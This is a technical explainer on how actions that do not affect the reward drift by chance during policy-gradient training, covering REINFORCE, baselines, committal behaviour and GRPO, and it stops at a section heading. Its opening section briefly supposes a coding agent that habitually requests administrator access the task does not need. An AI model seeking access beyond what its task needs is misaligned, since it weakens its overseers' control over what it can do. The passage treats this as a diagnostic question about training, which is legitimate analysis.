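# How actions that do not affect the outcome drift by chance in policy-gradient training

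## Why an action that does not matter gets zero credit on average

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high reward become more common. Policy-gradient methods do this by directly adjusting the probabilities of actions. Engineers use them to train robots, as well as language models that work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results.

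Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to a later result. In many agent tasks the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the simplest algorithms use that one number to strengthen or weaken every action in the attempt, including actions that had no effect on the result. A short derivation shows that the credit and blame for those actions cancel exactly on average. But a training run makes a finite number of attempts, and whatever fails to cancel changes the program's behaviour.

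Consider an agent that fixes software bugs. It receives a bug report, edits the code and submits its changes, and tests then pass or fail. On some tasks the agent first writes a plan in a notes file, which it never opens again. Suppose the file does not affect whether the tests pass. Real agents do something similar. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Anthropic's model wrote summaries and notes to disk without prompting, and sometimes used more tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) on summaries than on solving the problem.

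A useless notes file does little harm, but the same mathematics applies to any action that does not affect the reward. The opening habit could equally be a request for administrator access that the task does not need. If the request makes no difference to the tests and nobody penalises it, training affects it in the same way as the notes file. Someone who later finds that the agent asks for access on every task will want to know whether the reward favoured asking or the habit grew by chance. Training again with the same reward will probably bring the habit back if the reward favoured it, but might well produce an agent that never asks if the habit grew by chance.

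### The update rule

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current situation. Here it is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers are called weights. A rollout is one complete episode sampled from the policy, which for the bug-fixing agent runs from the bug report to the submitted fix. The return, R, is the rollout's total reward, which for this agent is 1 or 0.

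The oldest policy-gradient algorithm for neural networks, and still the template for many later ones, is REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined it by the following change to each weight after a trial:

change in weight = learning rate × (return − baseline) × score

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the step size. The baseline is a reference value, which can be zero. The score, which Williams called the "characteristic eligibility", is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action with respect to the weights. Moving the weights in this direction makes that action more likely. The update therefore makes the sampled action more likely when the return is above the baseline and less likely when it is below.

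For an episode with many steps and one reward at the end, Williams added up the scores of all the steps and multiplied the sum by the return minus a baseline. Each action's credit is therefore its own score times a number shared by every action in the rollout. He remarked that this episodic version learns especially slowly, since it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Language models are often still trained this way. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts of the same prompt, also gives every action in a rollout the same advantage, and *GraphHCA* (2026) lists this among GRPO's weaknesses for long tasks.

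Williams proved that when all weights share one learning rate, the average REINFORCE update equals that learning rate times the gradient of the expected return. If shifting probability towards the notes file cannot change the expected return, the gradient has no component in that direction, so the average update in that direction is zero. The direct proof is still useful because it shows the conditions behind this result, which matter when the average is not zero.

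### The expected score is zero

Fix one situation, s, and write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a there. Whatever the weights are, the probabilities add up to one:

Σ π(a | s) = 1

Differentiate both sides with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a constant, so

Σ ∇π(a | s) = 0

This is only the statement that probability gained by one action must come from the others. Now use the rule for differentiating a logarithm, ∇ log π = ∇π / π, which rearranges to ∇π = π ∇ log π. Substituting gives

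Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = 0

The left-hand side weights each action's score by its probability, so it is the expected score. Williams briefly states the second line in his appendix. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course in reinforcement learning, calls the full result the "expected grad-log-prob lemma" because it has no standard name.

These lines do not involve the reward. If we multiply the score by any number c that stays the same whichever action the policy samples, the expectation is c times zero. A baseline b is such a number, so subtracting it from the return changes the expected update by −b times the expected score, which is zero. A baseline therefore adds no bias.

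The third line holds only if the weights π(a | s) in the sum are the same probabilities as those inside the logarithm, so the rollouts must come from the current policy, not an older or altered copy of it.

### A yes/no choice

The agent either writes the notes file or does not. Suppose the policy computes the probability of writing it from a single unbounded number θ, the logit, using the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p, so the score is 1 − p when the agent writes the file and −p when it does not. Williams writes both cases as y − p, where y is 1 if the agent writes the file and 0 if it does not.

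Let Q₁ be the expected return of rollouts in which the agent writes the file and Q₀ the expected return of those in which it does not. Putting these averages in place of the actual return is legitimate, as OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves, because the score is already fixed once the situation and the action are known, and averaging over everything that happens afterwards affects only the return. The agent writes the file with probability p and earns credit (1 − p)Q₁ on average. It skips the file with probability 1 − p and earns −pQ₀. The expected credit is then

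p(1 − p)Q₁ − (1 − p)pQ₀ = p(1 − p)(Q₁ − Q₀)

If the file makes no difference, Q₁ equals Q₀ and the expected credit is zero for every value of p.

Suppose that p = 0.1, there is no baseline, and the agent solves every task, so the return is always 1. The agent writes the file in one rollout out of ten, which pushes the logit up by 0.9, and skips it in the other nine, each of which pushes the logit down by 0.1. Over ten typical rollouts, the pushes add up to 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.

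When the agent solves a task without the file, the update reinforces *not writing*, which lowers the probability of writing. Looking only at successful rollouts that contain the useless action shows the large positive push but misses these nine small negative ones. For example, *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the final reward goes back to every step, redundant actions in successful rollouts "may be mistakenly reinforced". This is true for a single rollout, but an action that has strictly no effect is not reinforced on average. The better complaint is that the credit is noisy. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) describes the credit that REINFORCE gives as *post hoc ergo propter hoc* (after this, therefore because of this), and adds that it is unbiased in expectation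 but typically has high variance.

### Baselines and advantage

The natural baseline is the policy's average return in the current situation. The return minus this baseline estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better the action does than the policy does on average there. If writing the file does not affect the outcome, writing it and skipping it both have a true advantage of zero.

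In the example where the agent always succeeds, a baseline of 0 gave credits of +0.9 and −0.1. A baseline of 1 makes every credit exactly 0, which removes the scatter without changing the mean. When the return varies for reasons unrelated to the file, using the average return as the baseline leaves some scatter, because individual returns fall above or below it.

Stanford's *Policy Gradients* course notes allow the baseline to depend on the situation, the time step and everything that happened earlier in the rollout, but not on the sampled action. A baseline that depends on the action can give nonzero average credit to an action that does not matter. If p is still 0.1 and the return is still always 1, but the baseline is 0.5 when the agent writes the file and 1 when it does not, then skipping the file gets zero credit and writing it gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The agent writes the file one time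 in ten, so the expected credit is 0.045. Training therefore makes writing the file steadily more common, even though it does not affect the return.

Multiplying the return by a factor that depends on the action has the same effect. The method that Huo and colleagues propose does this by scaling up a step's return when the environment's reply suggests progress and scaling it down when the reply suggests failure. If a reply such as "file created" counted as progress and raised the weight from 1 to 1.2, the notes file in the example would gain p(1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.018 per rollout on average. They want to favour steps that visibly do something, and their method raised task success over strong baselines in two test environments, so the bias may be worth accepting. However, it would also favour actions that have a visible effect but no use.

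Mesnard and colleagues asked whether a baseline could use information from after the action. In their example, Alice plays soccer in a new city, makes mistakes, and wins because her teammate Megan is very good. REINFORCE makes all of Alice's actions in the game more likely, including the mistakes. An ordinary baseline does not help, because Alice could not know Megan's skill beforehand and would have put the chance of winning at about half. A baseline that uses what Alice learned about Megan's skill during the game would be close to the actual result and give Alice's actions almost no credit. This is legitimate because Alice's play did not cause Megan's skill. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the hindsight information is independent of the action, given the situation, the gradient estimate stays unbiased and the variance of the advantage estimate is no higher than before.

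*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to language-model agents to try to suppress credit for actions that look irrelevant once the outcome is known. If an action really is irrelevant, its average credit is already zero, so suppressing that credit can only remove noise.

### A habit that goes with easy tasks

The cancellation holds even when the useless action and success occur together for some outside reason. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent writes the notes file on 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, and it solves 90 percent of the easy tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones whether or not it writes the file. About 51 percent of the successful rollouts then contain a notes file, against about 16 percent of the failures, so the file looks helpful even though it has no effect.

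REINFORCE avoids this mistake because the score subtracts p separately in each situation. The expected credit is 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 0 on easy tasks and 0.2 × (0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1) = 0 on hard tasks, so it averages to zero for any mix of the two.

The correlation would give the habit positive credit on average if the algorithm compared each action with the habit's overall frequency, which is 35 percent here. The average credit would then be 0.28 − 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.0875, where 0.28 is the share of all rollouts that both contain the file and succeed and 0.55 is the overall success rate. REINFORCE avoids this because its score uses the probability with which the policy sampled the action. If the policy writes the file more often on easy tasks, that probability is already higher on those tasks.

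In a real network, where many situations share the same weights, the score is y − p times the gradient of the logit. That gradient is fixed once the situation is known, so the expectation is still zero in each situation. (The shared weights do let updates meant for other, useful actions move the habit, which is a separate effect.)

### Rewards before and after the action

Some environments give rewards during an episode, such as a small one each time another test passes. An action at step 30 cannot affect a reward that arrived at step 10, but the simplest form of the update still multiplies the score at step 30 by the whole return, including that earlier reward.

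The lemma also covers rewards received before the action. When the action is chosen, those rewards are already fixed, so they act as constants multiplying a score whose expectation is zero. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) splits the return at time t, and every term from the past then drops out in expectation. This leaves the reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from the action onwards. OpenAI's course notes that the past terms have zero mean but nonzero variance, so dropping them removes noise and reduces the number of rollouts needed.

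The same argument does not allow us to drop the later rewards, because the action may have influenced them. OpenAI illustrates this with a person who chooses each morning, with equal odds, between jogging and going to work early. The chance of a jog is one half when judged from the day before, but zero once we know that the person went to work early. Knowing something that the choice influenced changes the odds of the choice, so the probabilities in the sum are no longer those of the policy and the expected score need not be zero.

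If the notes file has no influence on the return, then for a given task, the probability that the agent wrote it is still p after we learn that the tests passed. In this respect, a later reward that an action cannot influence behaves like a past one, and the same proof applies to both.

Reward-to-go can delete the rewards that came before an action because their timing shows the action did not influence them. Timing does not identify the later rewards that the action did not influence, so those stay in its credit. An opening action comes before every reward in the episode, so reward-to-go deletes nothing from its credit. When the only reward arrives at the end, it deletes nothing from any action's credit.

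### What "irrelevant" means

An action is outcome-irrelevant in a given situation if choosing it or not leaves the expected return unchanged (Q₁ = Q₀), with the current policy making all later choices. A stricter definition requires the whole distribution of returns to stay the same. When the return is either 0 or 1, the two definitions are equivalent because the success rate determines the distribution. With graded returns, they can differ. If writing the file changed a certain return of 1 into an equal chance of 0 or 2, the expected return would stay the same and the average credit would still be zero, but individual credits would vary more.

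Whether an action is irrelevant depends on the current policy. Writing notes at the start has no effect on the success rate if the agent never reopens them, but it begins to matter once training teaches the agent to consult them when it loses track of what it was doing. If the agent always fails a task, the return is 0 whatever it does, so even reading the bug report is irrelevant until the agent sometimes succeeds.

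Language models add a further complication, because the words in the notes file remain in the model's context, the text it takes as input at each step, even if the file leaves the tests and the code untouched. *Self-Credit* (2026) defines the agent's state as the task plus the entire history of its thinking, its actions and the environment's replies. By that definition, writing the file puts the agent in a different state for the rest of the episode.

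Text in the context measurably affects a model's response. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masked selected words in a prompt, held the model's response fixed, and measured how the probability of that response changed. Some words made the response more likely and others made it less likely. The experiments concern words in the prompt, but a model reads its own earlier output in much the same way. Cognition's experience suggests that such effects can matter in practice. Performance fell when its engineers relied on the model's notes instead of their own system for summarising the session. They compared two kinds of memory, so the result doesn't show whether writing notes is better than writing none.

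Exact irrelevance is therefore an idealisation, and it is probably rare for agents built on language models. The formula also applies to actions that matter slightly. If the file raises the success rate by two percentage points and p = 0.1, the expected credit is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0018 per rollout. In a successful rollout without a baseline, the actual credit is +0.9 if the agent takes the action and −0.1 if it does not. At least for a while, the probability of an action with a tiny effect will therefore move much like that of an action with none.

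### Zero on average is not zero in the sample

In the earlier example without a baseline, the agent writes the file one time in ten and always succeeds. In a batch of ten rollouts, the credits add up to zero only if exactly one rollout contains the file, which happens about 39 percent of the time. About 35 percent of batches contain no file, so their credits add up to −1 and push the logit down. The other 26 percent or so push it up. The textbook on robotics explains that the estimator is unbiased, but that any one finite batch can still differ from the true gradient.

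The next batch starts from the new value of p, and since the expected credit of an irrelevant action is zero at every value of p, later updates do not tend to correct the error. The changes in p add up like the steps of a random walk, at a speed that depends on the learning rate, on p and on how noisy the returns are. This movement is chance drift, which has a mean of zero and varies in direction from one training run to the next.

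*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes a policy-gradient method that converges to the best policy in expectation but not almost surely, so individual runs can settle on a worse policy.

Unlike chance drift, systematic bias arises when the expected update is not zero, either because the action does affect the return or because the algorithm breaks a condition of the proof, as with the baseline that depended on the action. The updates then tend to push the policy in the same direction from run to run, and averaging over more rollouts makes that push clearer instead of weaker.

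Some papers use "drift" for the average update, which is the opposite of chance drift. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) uses it this way for a model trained without an answer key. The model samples several answers to a question, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns a reward. With two possible answers, three samples and no baseline, the paper's formula for the average update simplifies to p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer. This is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4, whichever answer is correct. The more common answer earns more reward even if it is wrong, so the choice of answer affects the outcome. If twenty training runs start with one answer at 60 percent, that answer should become more common in most of them, provided the steps are small and the batches large. If writing a useless notes file started at 60 percent instead,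 it would become more common in some runs and less common in others.

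## Two equally good choices: how a policy commits to one by luck

The credit for writing a useless notes file averages zero, but how fast the probability of writing it changes depends on the size of the errors around that zero. These errors are easiest to measure in a single decision. The agent writes the file or skips it, finishes the episode, and receives a return R. Researchers call a problem with one decision and one reward a bandit, and each option an arm. Here both arms have the same average return.

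### How far one update moves the logit

With θ, p and y as before, learning rate α, baseline b and one rollout per update, the logit changes by

Δθ = α (R − b)(y − p)

The mean of this change is zero, so its variance is the average of its square. The file has no effect on the return, which makes R and y independent, so we can average (R − b)² and (y − p)² separately and multiply the results. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The average of (R − b)² is the variance of the return plus the squared distance between the mean return and the baseline. Therefore

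Var(Δθ) = α² p(1 − p) [Var(R) + (mean return − b)²]

The term in square brackets, which we call V, measures how far the return typically is from the baseline, and p(1 − p) measures how evenly the policy splits its probability between the two choices.

When the agent solves every task, a baseline of 1 makes V zero, so the logit doesn't move. With a baseline of 0, V is 1, and at p = 0.1 with a learning rate of 1, each update changes the logit by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. A baseline of 0.8 reduces that to 0.06. The return is the same in every rollout, so it carries no information about the file, but the logit still drifts because the baseline differs from the return.

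Most agents sometimes fail. If the return is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, its variance is q(1 − q). Without a baseline, V is q(1 − q) + q² = q. With the mean return as the baseline, V is q(1 − q). The baseline therefore reduces V from 0.9 to 0.09 on tasks that the agent solves 90 percent of the time, but only from 0.1 to 0.09 on tasks that it solves 10 percent of the time. At q = 0.5, V is still 0.25 with the best possible baseline.

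No number chosen before the action can do better, because the squared distance in the formula cannot fall below zero. *Beyond variance reduction* gives a general formula for the baseline that minimizes variance: the average of the returns, each weighted by the squared length of its score. If the return is independent of the action, the weights cancel and the formula gives the plain mean return. To remove the remaining drift, a baseline would have to include information about the luck itself, such as Megan's skill in the soccer example or whether the test server crashed.

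### How the steps add up

Each step has a mean of zero whatever happened earlier, so successive steps are uncorrelated and their variances add. After T updates the logit has moved by a standard deviation of about α√(T p(1 − p)V), as long as p has not changed much in the meantime. Suppose that the learning rate is 0.1, the agent succeeds half the time, the baseline is perfect and p starts at 0.1. One update moves the logit by about 0.015. After 2,500 updates the standard deviation is 0.75, which takes p to about 0.19 in a run that drifts up by that much and to about 0.05 in a run that drifts down. It takes four times as many updates to double the distance. (Averaging over many rollouts in each update makes every step smaller.)

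The same arithmetic shows how long the probability of a slightly useful action drifts much like that of a useless one. The lecture notes *Policy Gradient Methods* (Van Roy, 2025) simulate two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.96 and 0.94. Without a baseline, the policy moves erratically and does not reliably settle on the better arm, but it does so reliably when the baseline is the running average of past rewards.

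At p = 0.5 the better arm gains 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 per update on average, in units of the learning rate. The standard deviation of one update is about 0.49 without a baseline and 0.11 with a good one. Over T updates, the average total gain grows in proportion to T and its standard deviation in proportion to √T, so the two are equal after about 9,500 updates without a baseline and about 475 with a good one, if the learning rate is small enough to keep p near one half throughout.

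### A fair step in the logit is not a fair step in probability

The zero mean applies to the logit. The agent's behaviour depends on p, and p is a curved function of the logit.

For example, with no baseline, p = 0.1, a return that is always 1 and a learning rate of 1, the logit starts at −2.197. If the agent writes the file, the logit rises by 0.9 and p becomes 0.2146. If the agent skips the file, the logit falls by 0.1 and p becomes 0.0914. The average logit after the update is still −2.197, but the average probability rises to about 0.104 (0.1 × 0.2146 + 0.9 × 0.0914).

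Below p = 0.5 the logistic curve gets steeper as the logit rises, so an increase in the logit adds more probability than an equal decrease removes. Above p = 0.5 the curve flattens and the reverse holds. For small steps, the average change in p is half the second derivative of the logistic function, p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), times the variance of the step:

average change in p ≈ ½ α² V p²(1 − p)²(1 − 2p)

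This is positive below one half, zero at one half and negative above it. In the example it gives +0.0032, close to the exact +0.0037. It is largest near p = 0.28, where it is about 0.009 α²V. With a learning rate of 0.1 and V = 0.25, that is roughly 0.00002 per update, about 1/200 of the random movement of p.

The effect is therefore hard to see in a single run, but it can mislead someone who compares many. If a researcher trains a hundred agents from p = 0.1, their average probability could rise even though the reward doesn't depend on the file. The average logit is safer to compare, because chance drift leaves it unchanged.

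### Why a policy stays near 0 or 1

The variance of a step contains the factor p(1 − p), so the steps shrink as p approaches either end. With a learning rate of 0.1 and V = 0.25, the logit needs roughly the following number of updates to move by one unit, which multiplies or divides the odds of writing the file by about 2.7:

| p | Updates for a typical move of one unit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 |
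| 0.1 | 4,400 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 |
| 0.001 | 400,000 |

At p = 0.001 the agent writes the file in one rollout in a thousand. That rollout changes the logit by about 0.05, and each of the others by about 0.00005. A policy that has almost stopped writing the file therefore rarely gets an update large enough to move it back toward writing the file. The same happens near p = 1, where the agent rarely skips the file.

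Nothing else pulls the policy back either, because the average update is zero at every value of p. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result about the reasoning text that language models write before they answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, and the reward depends only on that check. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples. The paper proves that supervised fine-tuning puts a finite limit on how far the model's language can move away from human language, while RLVR puts no limit on it, because the reasoning text can change without lowering the expected reward. The theorem covers how much drift the reward permits, but how far a model actually drifts depends on the updates it receives.

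In theory, a policy that has drifted to an extreme eventually leaves it. A random walk whose steps are bounded and have mean zero either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. With a constant learning rate and a noisy return, the logit cannot settle, because at any finite logit p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the steps do not shrink to zero. Given unlimited training, p would therefore keep alternating between values arbitrarily close to 1 and arbitrarily close to 0, and its stays near each extreme would tend to grow longer. Real training stops after a limited number of updates, and the agent keeps whatever p it has then.

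Chance works differently when the frequency itself has no trend. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) models how often a token appears in a body of text as new text replaces old. The token's expected frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, and a token with no advantage that fills k of the M positions eventually takes over the whole corpus with probability k/M. A token at 10 percent therefore takes over one time in ten. In a policy, by contrast, neither option ever takes over completely, because the logistic function never reaches exactly 0 or 1. A logit that starts low eventually crosses zero, where the two options are in identical positions. With small steps and enough time, an option that started at 10 percent is therefore about as likely to be above one half as below it. This may take an enormous number of updates, but it explains how the average p can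 rise towards one half while most individual runs sit near 0 or 1.

### When a third option is worse

A tie between two good options behaves differently when the agent can also choose a bad one. Suppose that an agent can repair a bug with fix A or fix B, which both pass the tests and earn a return of 1, or with fix C, which fails and earns 0. Each fix has its own logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The average update to a fix's logit is the learning rate times the fix's probability times its advantage. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean return is 0.8, and the average updates divided by the learning rate are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B and 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 for C. Fix A's logit rises three times as much as fix B's, though the two fixes are equally good, because the agent already chooses A more often.

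This is systematic bias, because A gains on B on average whenever training starts from these probabilities. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) analyses the same tendency in language models. In its theoretical setting, a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its probability under the original model, which reduces the variety of the model's correct answers.

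This effect does not apply to the notes file as long as the choice to write it is separate from the choice of fix. If the agent starts out equally likely to choose A or B, chance first makes one fix more likely, and the average update then widens that fix's lead for as long as the agent still makes mistakes.

### Committal behaviour

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Wesley Chung, Valentin Thomas and colleagues study how a policy can become nearly deterministic too early, so that it almost always takes the same action. They call a quick move towards such a policy committal behaviour. They compare baselines that produce the same variance, so variance cannot explain any difference in the results.

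Most of the experiments use the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the update according to how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. For a softmax policy, this amounts to adding α(R − b)/π(a) to the logit of the sampled action, where π(a) is the action's probability, so rarer actions get larger steps.

Their main example has three arms that pay exactly 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with about 88 percent of its probability on the arm that pays nothing and less than 1 percent on the best one. At each step the researchers calculate the baseline with the lowest variance, then add or subtract one half. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at the starting value, so both changes raise it equally. They ran 15 training runs with each baseline:

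- With the lower baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs ended on the arm that pays 0.7.
- With the higher baseline, every run reached the best arm, though it could take longer.
- Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline itself also ended on the arm that pays 0.7.

The difference comes from the sign of (R − b). When the baseline is low, the return usually exceeds it, so the update makes whichever arm the policy sampled more likely. The policy then samples that arm more often, which strengthens it further. When the baseline is high, the update usually makes the sampled arm less likely and shifts probability to the others. A simpler test used two arms with rewards of 1 and 0, a baseline of −1, and 100 runs of 200 steps. At three increasing learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs ended on the arm with zero reward.

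Chung and colleagues also found committal behaviour with the plain policy gradient, which this reference uses for the notes file. Starting from equal probabilities, some of their 40 runs with the low baseline failed to reach the best arm in the time allowed, while all runs with the other baselines reached it. They note that such effects weaken when the learning rate is small.

If the arms are equal, none of these runs can end on a worse arm, but the update still makes the sampled action more or less likely. In the notes file example, the policy writes the file with probability p = 0.1 and the return is always 1. Baselines of 0 and 2 are both off by 1, so V is 1 for both. With a baseline of 0, writing the file raises p to 0.215 and skipping it lowers p to 0.091. With a baseline of 2, writing it lowers p to 0.043 and skipping it raises p to 0.109. For the plain policy gradient with small steps,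 the two random walks spread at almost the same rate, because their steps have the same mean and variance.

The natural policy gradient takes larger steps in the logit as p approaches 0 or 1, where the plain gradient's steps shrink. When the options are equal, its step has variance α²V/(p(1 − p)). With no baseline, a return of 1, a learning rate of 1 and p = 0.5, the first rollout moves the logit by 2 and raises the sampled option's probability to 0.88. If the agent keeps choosing that option, its probability rises to 0.96, then 0.985, then 0.994. The infinite product of these probabilities is the chance that the agent repeats its first choice forever, which is about 82 percent even though the other option is just as good.

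### Committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this behaviour with a committal rate, which describes how fast an action's probability approaches 1 when the policy samples that action at every update. If the remaining probability shrinks like 1/t^κ after t updates, the committal rate is κ. They prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

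The plain policy gradient with a softmax has a committal rate of exactly 1. Each repetition raises the logit by α(1 − p)R, so the steps shrink as p nears 1. After t repetitions, the logit has grown like the logarithm of t, and the probability of the other options has fallen like 1/t. If two options start at probability one half, with a return of 1 and a learning rate of 1, it takes about 100 repetitions to bring the other option down to 1 percent. The natural policy gradient needs four. Its steps do not shrink as p nears 1, so the probability of the other options falls exponentially and the committal rate is infinite.

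The threshold of 1 comes from summing the probability of trying another action over all steps. If that probability falls like 1/t, the sum is infinite and the policy is certain to try another action eventually. If it falls like a higher power of 1/t, the sum is finite and the policy may never try one. Mei and colleagues prove that the natural policy gradient without a baseline can converge to any of the available actions, each with positive probability. The same happens if the algorithm divides each update by its length, because even a tiny gradient then produces a full-sized step.

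Their convergence theorems assume a single best action and rewards without noise. The definition of the committal rate and the proof that the plain gradient's rate is 1 do not need a best action, so both apply to equally good options. The researchers argue that popular algorithms such as PPO build on the natural policy gradient, and that this helps explain why training results vary so much with the random seed. They suggest running several copies and keeping the best, but when the options are equally good, every copy earns the same return, so this does not select against an unwanted habit.

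*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a sequel by members of both teams, examines why a baseline fixes the natural policy gradient. With the policy's average return as the baseline, the committal rate falls from infinity to 1. As one action comes to dominate, the average return approaches that action's own reward, so the difference between them shrinks and so does the step. The baseline helps by making the algorithm less aggressive, not by reducing variance, since the variance of the update is unbounded with or without it.

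When the two options are equal and the return has no noise, every reward equals the average, so subtracting the average as a baseline stops all movement. With noisy returns, the convergence proof sets the learning rate in proportion to the size of the sampled action's true advantage, so the learning rate is zero when the options are equal. Nobody knows the true advantage during real training, and an ordinary learning rate would let the policy keep moving.

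The paper's simulation shows how long a policy can stay on the slightly worse of two nearly tied actions. It has 20 actions with very noisy rewards. The average reward is about 0.97 for the best action and 0.95 for the second best. The policy started with 88 percent of its probability on the second best and stayed there for about eight million updates before it moved to the best one.

### Convergence proofs and ties

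The plain policy gradient has stronger guarantees, but they also depend on one option being better. Chung and colleagues prove that it reaches the better of two arms if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Their proof relies on the average growth of the logit, which is proportional to the difference between the arms and is therefore zero when the arms are equal. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves convergence for a small constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant learning rate. Both assume that no two options have the same average reward. The later paper leaves ties as an open question, though its researchers believe the algorithm still works. When two options are equally good, any policy earns the best possible return, so a proof that covered ties would not determine how often the agent writes the notes file.

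One step of the newer proof does not rely on the rewards being different, so it also applies when they are equal. It shows that the plain policy gradient never ends up sampling only one action forever, whatever the learning rate. A policy that has settled on one of two equal options will therefore eventually try the other again.

That point can be very far away if the learning rate is large. The paper's experiment with four options used ten runs of a million updates for each learning rate. All the runs with learning rates of 1 and 10 came close to the best option. One run at 100 and three at 1,000 were still stuck near a worse option at the end.

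Suppose an agent chooses between two options that both give a return of 1, trains without a baseline, and has made the same choice in its first 10 updates. By a rough calculation, the chance that it keeps making that choice through update 10,000 is about 0.1 percent with a learning rate of 1, but about 50 percent with a learning rate of 10.

If the learning rate shrinks over time instead, the policy can stop changing before it commits to either option. The convergence proof by Chung and colleagues requires the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum. When the options are equally good, this also makes the total variance of the logit finite, so the logit settles at a random value and p stays between 0 and 1. For example, with a learning rate of 1/t at update t, a starting p of 0.1, a success rate of one half and a perfect baseline, a typical run ends with p between about 0.08 and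 0.12.

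## Eight rollouts of one prompt: chance credit in small groups

The examples so far used a baseline known in advance. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how often a language model will solve a given prompt, so the training program estimates this from several attempts and compares each attempt with the group's average. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual group size as 4 to 16 rollouts. In groups this small, a useless notes file is often, by chance, more common in the successful rollouts than in the failed ones.

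### GRPO and its relatives

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in 2024 for a mathematics model, and it spread after the company used it to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO samples G rollouts of a prompt and gives each one the advantage

advantage = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation

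This number multiplies the score of every action in the rollout. (GRPO also clips large changes to the policy, which the calculations below leave out.)

Several other methods change one part of the formula. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the mean of the other G − 1 rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") keeps the group mean but also drops the division. DAPO keeps the division but replaces any group whose returns are all equal with a newly sampled one.

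The proof that an irrelevant action gets zero credit on average applies directly to RLOO, because the other rollouts' returns do not depend on what the agent did in this one. The group mean is less tidy, since it includes the rollout's own return. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show how little this changes. The returns in a group add up to the rollout's own return plus G − 1 times the mean of the others, and rearranging gives

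return − group mean = (G − 1)/G × (return − mean of the others)

With eight rollouts, subtracting the group mean gives 7/8 of the RLOO advantage. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the same factor for the expected gradient. A learning rate 8/7 times as large removes the difference.

### Four successes and four notes files

Suppose the agent attempts a bug fix eight times, four attempts succeed, and four contain a notes file. The file does not affect the outcome, so all 70 ways of placing four files among the eight attempts are equally likely.

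Before any division, each success has an advantage of +1/2 and each failure −1/2. The push on the logit is the sum of advantage × (y − p) over the group. The advantages add up to zero, so p drops out, and the push is simply the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain a file:

| Successful rollouts with a file | Arrangements | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 16 | −1 |
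| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | +2 |

Writing the file gets positive credit in 17 of the 70 arrangements, none in 36 and negative credit in 17. The average credit is exactly zero, but almost half of the groups change the probability of writing the file. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 1/2 here, so it doubles the credit.

The pushes are lopsided when success and the file are both rare. If one rollout succeeds and one contains a file, the group mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. GRPO then gives the successful rollout an advantage of √7, about +2.65, and each failure −0.38. The file is in the successful rollout with probability 1/8, so its credit weight is +2.65 with probability 1/8 and −0.38 with probability 7/8, which averages to zero. Some programs use G − 1 instead of G when calculating the standard deviation, as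 *Dr. OPD* (2026) does, which changes the weights to +2.47 and −0.35.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the weight of a success as the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, and warns that a lone correct answer reached by luck gets a disproportionately large weight. The situation may not occur often enough in a single training run for the small penalties to cancel that weight. After five such groups, about half of all runs have had only penalties, which total −1.9. The other half have had at least one lucky success and total at least +1.1.

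### The credit is a covariance

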